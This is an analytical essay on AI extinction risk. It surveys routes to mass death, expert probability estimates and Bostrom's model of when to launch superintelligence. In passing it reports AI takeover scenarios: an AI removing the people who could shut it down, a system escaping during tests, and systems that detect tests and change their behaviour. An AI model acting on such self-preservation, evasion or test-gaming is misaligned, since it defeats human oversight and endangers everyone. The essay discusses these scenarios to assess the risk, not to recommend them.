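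These cases show that training does not reliably produce obedience, but not that a more capable system would seek power over humanity or succeed in taking it. Truthdig's 2023 article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* objects that nobody has plausibly explained how AGI could kill every person on Earth, including people in the Amazon and Antarctica. The usual answer is that we cannot foresee its methods, just as a Neanderthal could not have foreseen aircraft or brain surgery. The article replies that once we appeal to technology beyond human understanding, anything could happen, including AGI leaving us alone. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, similarly told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could disprove.

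Not knowing the method is little comfort in itself. A beginner at chess can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without predicting a single move. But the beginner knows the grandmaster wants to win, whereas people disagree about what goals a future AI would have. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that extinction is nearly certain, but much weaker against the claim that the risk is substantial. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

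Extinction also takes more than the collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an event that killed billions would still leave survivors, so an argument for extinction has to explain what kills the rest. Loss of control offers an explanation that the other routes lack, because an AI, unlike a virus, might search for the survivors. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, suggests that an AI would have an incentive to remove everyone who could switch it off if it wanted to keep running and had robots to do its physical work. He presents this as a possibility that nobody yet knows how to rule out.

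### Engineered pandemics

Natural pandemics give a sense of the scale. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, equivalent to more than 200 million in today's population. An engineered disease could in principle be worse, because natural selection does not optimise viruses to kill as many people as possible.

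AI could contribute to deaths by helping a person or by acting alone. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that many people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, so a much smarter system could trick someone into making something dangerous. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks an AI with an automated laboratory might not need a human helper.

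The best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience biology tasks related to work with viruses. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. The core tasks were too hard for nearly everyone. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed them, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%).

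Mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial also did not test the stronger models of 2026 or trained biologists, who might gain more because they already have the manual skills. The need for these skills is the main reason to doubt this route in general. If laboratory work delays cures, it also delays weapons, at least until machines can do it.

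### War between states racing for AGI

A war between nuclear powers could kill far more people than any pandemic on record. According to a study cited by Truthdig, about 3 billion people would survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which implies more than 5 billion deaths.

Rendall and colleagues describe how a race for AGI could lead to such a war. Competing governments would automate more of their armed forces, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They would also find it hard to judge each other's strength, because they can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and two sides that both expect to win are more likely to fight. The greatest danger might come if one state seemed about to gain a decisive lead, because its rival could decide to strike while it still had a chance. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where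 a crisis between the United States and China is already possible.

States have started preventive wars before, but Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would start one over superintelligence. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The two countries leading in AI both have nuclear weapons, so attacking the other's data centres would be extremely dangerous. Spies might steal the leading country's methods and erase its advantage. Some analysts also think that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

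A nuclear war could also happen without AGI, so an estimate should count only the additional risk. If the race to build AGI raised the probability of a war that kills 5 billion people from a hypothetical 1% to 2%, it would add 50 million expected deaths, even if no AI escaped control. That is close to the middle estimate of deaths averted in the first decade.

### Attacks on infrastructure and the collapse of societies

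AI could also kill indirectly by disabling power grids, water supplies or hospitals. In June 2024 criminals attacked a company that handled blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later concluded that the delays had contributed to a patient's death. Few people have died from such attacks, partly because engineers usually restore services within hours or weeks. When hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015, workers switched it back on by hand the same day. To kill millions, attackers would have to keep services down across whole countries for months and defeat every repair. AI might make attacks much more frequent and harder to stop, but it would also help defenders find weaknesses first.

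Political or economic collapse would be slower. Scher and colleagues worry that rapid automation could destabilise economies and that mass surveillance could give a few people extreme power. Both kinds of failure have killed on a large scale before. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had an estimated 2.5 to 3 million more adult deaths in the ten years from 1992 than it would have had at its earlier death rates. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people in a state where few officials dared to report the truth.

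Neither case involved AI, so they show only how deadly economic or government failure can be. The main doubt is whether AGI would cause such a failure. AGI might make societies rich enough to support everyone who lost a job, and slow change would give governments time to react. Deaths by this route are the hardest to estimate because each would have several causes, such as poverty, alcohol, bad policy and broken health services.

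### Deaths linked to AI so far

Nobody keeps a complete count of deaths that AI has contributed to. The best-known chatbot cases are suicides. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI. Adam Raine, aged 16, died in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Their families sued the companies, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. To attribute a suicide to a chatbot, we have to judge what would have happened without it. A full account would also include people who are alive because a chatbot persuaded them to seek help, but nobody has counted them.

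Road deaths are somewhat easier to trace. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in March 2018. Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes but needs an attentive driver, and in April 2024 American road-safety officials reported 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of it appeared to play a part. Waymo's low rate of serious injuries suggests that better systems may already prevent more deaths than they cause.

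Military use may account for the largest number of deaths. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent only seconds on each name before approving a strike. The army disputed this account and said that its analysts check targets independently. Many people died in the strikes, but if the army had chosen targets by older methods, its strikes might have killed many of the same people or others in their place. David Krueger, who heads a non-profit focused on large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly let AI make decisions, including whom to kill in a war.

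The known deaths linked to AI are a tiny fraction of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur each day. This is little evidence about AGI, because even people who expect a catastrophe would expect few deaths so far. They think a catastrophe would require abilities that current systems lack.

### What experts say about the probability

The largest source of expert opinion is AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has compared specialists with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. Other figures come from individual researchers. Several of them spoke out after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic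 employee, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone.

| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | None | Median 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Superforecasters (FRI) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
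| AI specialists (FRI) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | None | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
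| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | Human extinction | None | About 50% |
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | 2023–24 | Extinction caused by AI | None | Below 0.01% |

The rows describe different events, so they are not directly comparable. The AI Impacts question includes a future in which people survive but lose all power, which need not involve any deaths. Amodei's wording covers disasters well short of extinction. Forecasters in the FRI tournament also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among specialists, several times each group's figure for extinction.

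The period also makes a large difference. Hinton's 10% applies to the next ten years, so his figure for the whole century should be higher. SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Irving compared the odds to a coin toss in an interview for the non-profit Palisade Research, but gives no period. Estimates also depend on what the forecaster expects governments to do. Someone who expects them to act in time could think AI just as dangerous as Irving does and still give a much lower figure. We therefore need to check whether a forecaster was counting on government action before using a low forecast to argue that such action is unnecessary.

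Another widely quoted 10% estimate covers financial losses as well as deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, who estimated harms over five years with and without additional precautions. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, they saw a 10% chance of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses if AI safeguards do not improve. A severe hurricane can cause financial losses that large while killing fewer than 2,000 people, so the estimate includes outcomes in which hardly anyone dies.

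### How far to trust these numbers

All of these probabilities are judgements. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from millions of earlier houses, but nobody has built a superintelligence before, so there is no such record. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk and that 10% seems "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Other experts avoid numbers. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, speaks only of a "meaningful risk" that humans will irreversibly lose control in the very near term, as reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

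People who worry about AI might also be more likely to answer surveys about it. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers in December 2024, but only about a tenth replied, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers part of this worry well. The invitation for the 2023 survey did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, so activists did not produce the result. But the same finding means the number deserves less weight as expert knowledge, since people who had barely considered the question gave the same median as everyone else.

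Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that asking about extinction in this way inflates the danger. The 2023 survey asked the question in several versions and got medians of 5% or 10%, so small changes in wording affect estimates of risk only moderately. They affect estimates of dates much more. In the latest survey, researchers put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but on the automation of every occupation only by 2098. The answers are 56 years apart, although the two events are nearly the same. Respondents whose estimates of timing depend so much on wording probably do not have precise views about extinction either.

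The agreement around 10% is also weaker than it looks. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers in the latest survey answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more. He concludes that the field has no consensus for outsiders to trust. Some of the apparent agreement may come from people repeating a figure they have read. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 241 AI models from 33 developers were given the survey question, their answers clustered around 10%. The models had most likely learned the published figure. People read the same newspapers, so another expert's estimate of 10% is not necessarily independent evidence.

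The people who speak publicly are also a selected group. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania. Some critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. LeCun, at the other extreme, ran AI research at a company that opposed many proposed restrictions. These are reasons to look for forecasters with less at stake, though they don't settle who is right.

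Superforecasters fit that description. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, calls FRI's polls the best attempt found so far, because FRI checks forecasts against what happens. Early results on AI progress, though, count against the superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, around 2035. The specialists said 2030, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' low figure for extinction may rest partly on the same expectation of slow progress. It may also reflect a sound habit of distrusting dramatic predictions, which the Olympiad result does not test.

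The surveys give little support for any exact figure, but they are still good evidence that informed people don't consider the danger negligible. Someone who has to choose a number could reasonably start with 1% to 25%, the range covering the middle half of researchers' answers in the latest survey, and check whether their decision changes within it. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, the expected toll would be between 83 million and about 2.1 billion deaths. It would be lower if people lost power but survived in some of these catastrophes.

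### Would superintelligence kill the people it was meant to save?

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the claim that delaying AGI would cause more deaths. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky agrees that superintelligence could in principle cure cancer and ageing. But he argues that building it now would not save the patients, because it "kills exactly the same people", along with their doctors and families. He and Soares also reject the choice between AGI now and no AGI ever, and want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after learning how to make it safe.

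Whether the reply is correct depends first on how likely the catastrophe is. Let *q* be the probability of catastrophe, *B* the number of deaths that a successful AGI would prevent, and *N* the number of people alive. In expectation, launching AGI prevents *(1 − q) × B* deaths and causes *q × N*. If *q* is close to 1, as the authors believe, the benefit almost vanishes and their reply is correct. If *q* is 10%, nine-tenths of the benefit remains, and "the same people" is inaccurate. Launching AGI could still be a terrible decision, because it would cause 830 million deaths in expectation, mostly among people who were not about to die. But the sick would keep most of their hope of a cure.

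Bengio's version of the argument does not depend on near-certainty that AGI would kill everyone. He writes that even if AGI quickly doubled life expectancy, the bet would not be worth much if it meant risking everyone's death, and that it may be wiser to find the cure for cancer a little later. This version is easier to defend, though he does not say how small the risk would have to be for the bet to be worthwhile.

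Like others who favour delay, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the extra time would make AGI safer, since otherwise waiting would only postpone the catastrophe. They believe the problem can be solved with enough time.

Lastly, they claim that people who are ill today would have better chances without a race to superintelligence. They point to ordinary medical research, narrow AI, and preserving the brains of people who die so that later medicine can revive them. The first two are real alternatives, although AI-designed drugs still take years to test. Brain preservation is far more speculative, since nobody has revived a preserved human brain. A patient with a year to live might die before a cure arrived, with or without a race. People with ten or twenty years left have more to lose from a delay, and whether waiting is better for them depends on how much safer it would make the launch.

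## Comparing lifespans with and without AGI, and choosing when to launch

A delay is worthwhile if the extra safety adds more life-years than people lose by waiting. Bostrom's 2026 paper expresses this comparison mathematically, starting with a very simple model and adding one complication at a time.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky heart operation. He prefers this to the comparison some writers make with Russian roulette, because he thinks not building it isn't safe either. Without a bypass, the patient has a small risk of a fatal heart attack every day and will probably die within months. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many years of better health. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and hope to live that long.

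The comparison with surgery makes the decision to launch look more urgent than it is, because the patient has months to live and the average person has decades. Surgeons also know how many earlier patients died on the operating table, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, people can launch superintelligence immediately or never. If they never launch it, the average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding.

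He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine abolishes ageing. Everyone's mortality hazard (their chance of dying in a given year) then falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, between 0.05% and 0.08%, and stays there. At a constant 0.07%, people live for about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). Some would still die in accidents next year, and a few would live for 5,000 years.

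Let *P* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then gives people an expected (1 − *P*) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 years as long as *P* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even if *P* is 90%, people would live 140 more years on average.

The general rule gives the break-even risk, the catastrophe probability at which launching neither raises nor lowers expected life-years:

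*break-even risk = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)*

Here *m₀* is the mortality hazard without AGI and *m₁* is the hazard after a successful launch. With a constant hazard *m*, people live for another 1/*m* years on average, so *m₀* is 1/40 and *m₁* is 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is *q₀* before launch and *q₁* after. If these are equal, they cancel out and the answer is 97%.

Suppose AGI cures many diseases but does little about ageing, so people have 60 years left instead of 40. The break-even risk falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life after launch were also twice as good, it would rise to 67%. So the 97% figure depends on AGI either ending ageing or making life enormously better.

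The 97% figure also depends on treating "never" as the only alternative. A dying patient might accept an operation with a 97% death rate if no other were available, but he would still wait a week if the risk would then be 50%. The figure therefore has very little bearing on a proposal to launch AGI a year or two later.

### How long to wait

Bostrom next assumes that people can choose the launch date and that safety research steadily reduces the risk. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens.

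Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1-in-40 chance of dying this year, and safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth each year. If that probability is 50% now, waiting a year reduces it to 45%. A five-point higher chance of living for 1,400 years is worth 70 life-years per person, or 70,000 in all. The group also lives for about 1,000 life-years during the delay, before facing the risk. Waiting is clearly better, even though 25 people die during the delay and each loses a 50% chance of living for 1,400 years, a total loss of 17,500 life-years.

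If the risk is already down to 10%, the same delay reduces it by only one percentage point. The delay therefore gains 14,000 life-years, plus the 1,000 that people live while waiting. But the 25 people who die during the delay lose a 90% chance of a very long life, or 31,500 life-years in total, so launching now is better.

The changeover point follows from writing this comparison in symbols. Let *k* be the yearly rate at which the risk falls. For each person, a short delay gains *k* × *P* / *m₁* life-years from the lower risk, plus 1 for the time lived before launch, and loses *m₀* × (1 − *P*) / *m₁* through earlier deaths, all measured per year of delay. Waiting is better when the gains are larger. Multiplying both sides by *m₁* and rearranging gives the rule:

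*wait while P is above (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)*

With a 10% yearly fall in risk, the threshold is about 19%. Starting from 50%, the risk takes about nine years to get there. Bostrom doesn't state the rule in this form, but it agrees with the appendix to his paper. His formula for the best wait, starting from a risk *P₀*, is

*(1/k) × ln[P₀ × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

where *ln* is the natural logarithm. That is exactly how long a risk falling at rate *k* takes to drop from *P₀* to the threshold. The two rules also fit together. If safety research achieves nothing, *k* is zero and the threshold becomes 1 − *m₁*/*m₀*, the same 97% as before.

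The appendix formula gives these waits for other starting risks and speeds of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | None | 9 years | 18 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
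| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom reports the same pattern from his own calculations. Low risks justify an immediate launch unless safety research is exceptionally fast. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow but still useful, because very fast progress makes long waits unnecessary and very slow progress makes most of them pointless.

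In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching at once gives an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting about nine years raises this to 910. Waiting 40 years makes the launch very safe, but 63% of the people die before it happens, and the average drops to about 540 years.

That last figure shows a weakness in the model. A constant annual hazard of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. The UN projects that under 0.8% of the world's population will die in 2026, compared with 2.5% in the model, because most people alive are young or middle-aged. A short delay therefore leads to far fewer deaths than the model predicts.

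The death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but it should average roughly 1% a year over the next two decades. Using 1% in the rule instead of 2.5% lowers the threshold from 19% to about 8% and lengthens the wait from nine years to about 17. It doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never, because that depends only on the average number of years people have left.

### Discounting, quality of life and caution

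The next refinements concern how people value the years they might gain. Applying the formulas in Bostrom's appendices to the same example, with the original hazard of 1 in 40, gives the following results:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% yearly discount | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discount, life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
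| 3% discount, life after launch ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |
| 3% discount, life twice as good, people averse to risk | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting gives less weight to a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, a year of life 24 years from now counts about half as much as one today. The 1,400 years after launch then count as about 33, and the 40 years without AGI count as about 18. Life after launch now counts for less than twice as much as life without AGI, down from 35 times as much, so people have more reason to protect their present lives by waiting.

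If life would be better after launch, the best launch date is earlier, because each year of waiting is a year of worse life. But even if life after launch were infinitely good, the best wait in the example would still be about three and a half years, because a safer launch improves people's chances of being alive to enjoy it. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, so impatient people would launch earlier to start the better life sooner.

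The last row accounts for people's caution about risking their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although the average outcome is the same as not playing. Bostrom models this by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, using estimates from studies of how people value length of life. People who are cautious in this way would wait slightly longer to launch AGI. But nobody in those studies has had a real choice about living for centuries, so the true amount of caution could be quite different.

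All these waits are averages over the population. Bostrom notes that giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor would shorten them.

### Why safety progress may come in a burst

So far the model has assumed that researchers can launch AGI today and that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks neither assumption is realistic. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on stronger ones. Once it exists, they can study the real system, run it under tight restrictions and use its abilities to speed up their work.

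He therefore expects safety progress to be very rapid in the first weeks or months after AGI becomes available, and fast for perhaps another year. He then expects it to slow as researchers run out of easier problems, and to become very slow after several more years.

The waiting rule explains why this favours a short pause. Suppose AGI arrives with a 50% probability of catastrophe, and this risk falls at a rate of 90% a year for three months, then by 50% over the following year. The thresholds for launching at those speeds are about 1% and 3%. The risk stays above them, so people should keep waiting. After 15 months the risk is down to 14%. If safety progress then slows to 5% a year, the threshold rises to 32%, so the best time to launch is when that slowdown begins, even though launching is still far from safe.

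In Bostrom's own version, which includes discounting, better life after launch and some caution, the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. He also considers shortening the period before AGI exists, which is the better choice in many of his scenarios because a year of safety research before AGI achieves less than a year spent on the finished system. In one scenario, AGI would arrive in five years by default, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

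That conclusion relies heavily on the burst of safety progress. Bostrom gives reasons to expect this burst but has no data on its size. If researchers had to solve some problems before an AGI existed, for example because a dangerous system could escape during its first tests, hurrying towards AGI would leave them less time to do so.

### Safety tests and changing death rates

Waiting can also give people information about the risk. Bostrom adds tests to the model and supposes that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time.

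These tests are crude, but even one would be informative. Before any test, the average of the seven possible risks is 50%. That estimate would fall to about 20% if the system passed a first test and rise to about 80% if it failed. So whoever controls the launch should decide which test results would justify it, rather than fix a date in advance. They could then launch early if the tests go well and late if they don't.

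Bostrom warns that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. His model assumes that dangerous systems usually fail the tests, but some current systems already recognise tests and change their behaviour. If a dangerous AGI could reliably do the same, passing would be weak evidence that it was safe.

Death rates might also change before launch. Bostrom fears that systems just short of AGI could raise them. When he doubles the death rate during the pause, the best pause becomes somewhat shorter. A medical breakthrough without AGI would have the opposite effect. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten.

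### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before putting it into wide use. A pause before AGI exists would gain little safety while people continued to die. Each month of research would remove the most risk once AGI exists, so a pause would be more useful then.

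Unlike the ship's captain, who can stop at the dock, a company that races to AGI may not be able to stop before launching it. Its competitors could be only months behind, and investors and governments could be expecting it to launch. Speeding up the race in the hope of pausing later could make the pause less likely. Bostrom partly recognises this. He thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he says current leads are only a few months. In his calculations, the best pause is often longer than that, so developers would need to cooperate or governments would have to intervene.

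A government ban could last longer, but politicians might keep it in force after the danger had passed. An international ban would stop the work from moving abroad, but it would need much stronger enforcement. Bostrom also considers a more limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. That might work when the two countries are level and neither can stop alone without falling behind.

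He lists many ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could make things worse. If a pause came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Badly written rules could add paperwork without making AI safer. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes if the rules made an exception for national security. Countries might cheat on an agreement or accuse one another of cheating. Campaigners might become violent, and AI companies might respond by playing down the danger.

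A pause could also cause AI abilities to jump when it ended, if developers stopped training large models but engineers kept improving chips and algorithms. Society would then have had no chance to get used to systems of intermediate strength. A strict pause could avoid this by covering chips and algorithms as well, but it would need more surveillance, and Bostrom worries that the enforcers could become oppressive.

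Finally, a temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. A rule based on risk offers some protection. If people agree to launch once the risk is below 19%, and it falls as expected, the remaining wait gets shorter every year. The pause could still become permanent if they kept changing the threshold or could not agree on how large the risk was.

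These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are or subtract them from the benefits of waiting. Many also apply only to a bad pause. A fair assessment would also list the dangers of a fast launch, including war between rivals and developers cutting corners on safety. Bostrom himself mentions that a failed campaign might still do some good, for instance by attracting money for safety research.

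### Two related models

Bostrom cites earlier models of the same trade-off that have different starting points. Binder's 2021 model concerns humanity's survival rather than individual lifespans. Each year without superintelligence carries some risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered virus. A successful launch of superintelligence would remove this risk. Under this model, humanity should launch when waiting longer would add as much risk from other causes as it would remove from the launch.

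If *h* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and *k* is again the rate at which launch risk falls, people should wait while launch risk is above *h* / (*k* + *h*). This is the rule derived above, with extinction in place of individual deaths and no danger left after a successful launch. If *h* is 0.1% and launch risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 1%, compared with 19% for individual deaths. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is about 38 years instead of nine.

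Most of the disagreement about when to launch AGI can come from how people define the danger of waiting. The hazard is 1% or more if they count each person's death, and much smaller if they count only the end of humanity.

Binder also noticed that someone who feels personally threatened will accept a larger risk than is best for humanity. For example, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the launch risk fell below about 9%. If researchers share a new safety technique that cuts that risk from 12% to 8%, the government launches instead of waiting, and humanity faces an 8% risk when it should have waited for 1%. Better safety methods can therefore increase the total danger if they lead an impatient government or company to launch too soon.

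In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant chance of extinction in every year of use, and a planner decides how long to keep using it. With a 1% yearly risk, for instance, the total risk reaches about a third after 40 years.

According to Bostrom's summary, the risk people will accept in Jones's model depends strongly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as they get richer. People will accept considerable danger for growth if a second house adds almost as much to their lives as the first, but they will stop early if being rich soon brings little further benefit, because they have a good life to lose and not much to gain. The tolerable risk becomes much larger once AI also reduces deaths, because extra years of life stay valuable after extra money has lost most of its value.

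One weakness of Binder's and Jones's models is that they treat the danger of AI as a known number, as does every version of Bostrom's model except the one with safety tests.

### Does the model approve of killing most people?

Suppose a government could give 1,400 more years of life to 3% of humanity by killing the other 97%. That would average 42 more years per person, slightly above the present 40. In the simplest model, this is as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years. Bostrom allows this reading in a footnote, saying that the probability of catastrophe could stand more generally for the expected share of people who die. Nearly everyone would find the government's plan monstrous, so critics conclude that something is wrong with the model.

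Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out caution, fairness and much else. He also thinks that allowing technological progress to continue may differ morally from killing people, even if the expected numbers are the same. The government's plan would also leave a few people with enormous lifespans and the rest with nothing, which many people would think unfair even if a lottery chose the survivors.

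The reply works when the objection uses the 97% figure, but critics can repeat the objection using the later models. In the example above, the best launch date still carries a 19% risk. In the basic model, that is equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people alive today so that the rest can live far longer.

The gamble is also worse than the massacre in one respect, because a failed launch would leave nobody alive, whereas the government's plan would leave 3% of humanity to have children and rebuild.

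Even a little concern for later generations can delay the best launch date considerably. If people now alive would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to protect humanity's future, they could wait nearly 20 years in the example instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. Around the date that is best for them, a longer wait reduces their life expectancy relatively little and makes humanity much safer.

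Bostrom has said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it overall. He studies it as one consideration among several, and points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. Critics answer that governments do plan for climate change and nuclear waste well beyond the lifetimes of today's voters. Both observations can be true, since people can care more about themselves than about later generations and still regard the end of humanity as a terrible loss.

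The model also treats a catastrophe as a quick death for everyone. This leaves out outcomes that could be worse. AGI might let a few people control everyone else permanently, or it might keep people alive in misery. If such outcomes are at all likely, the acceptable risk is lower than the formulas give.

### Longer lives without AGI, and the figure of 1,400 years

The best wait also depends on how long people would live without AGI. Bostrom assumes in his main results that remaining life expectancy stays at 40 years. Critics complain that he treats medical progress without AGI as a side case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. If ordinary medicine and narrow AI doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the threshold in the example would fall from 19% to 10%, and the best wait would grow from nine years to about 15.

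In the basic model, a complete cure for ageing developed without AGI would remove the reason to hurry. With *m₀* equal to *m₁*, the threshold is zero, so people should wait as long as safety research keeps reducing the risk. Bostrom gets shorter waits when he tests this case because he also discounts the future and assumes life after launch is better in other ways. With a lower discount rate, the waits can be very long.

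Reliable brain preservation would also reduce the cost of waiting, but it remains speculative and very few people sign up.

Other critics call the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. In an interview on The a16z Show, Bostrom defended an estimate of 1,200 to 1,400 years as perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". He had called the figure conservative in the paper, partly because it leaves out the possibility that people could keep backup copies of their minds. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* dates the interview to 19 November 2026 and notes that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that people could live so long.

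Raising the 1,400-year figure would change the timing very little. If people could live for a million years after launch, the threshold in the example would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, and the best wait would still be about nine years. But if AGI gave people only 60 more years, the threshold would fall to about 6% and the best wait would be over 19 years. Critics of the figure should therefore ask whether AGI would defeat ageing at all.

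The model also assumes that everyone receives the treatments. If only one person in five did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 312 years and the break-even risk would still be 87%. But the other four would be risking their lives for a benefit that only others received.

### Will people quote the model as policy?

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to deny responsibility. Bostrom's paper considers only existing people and leaves later generations for future work, so he can tell critics that he was merely working out what follows from one moral view. Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares.

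He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, and that they would not accept even 1%. This is a guess, since he cites no survey. He adds that Bostrom never discusses whether the public should have to consent.

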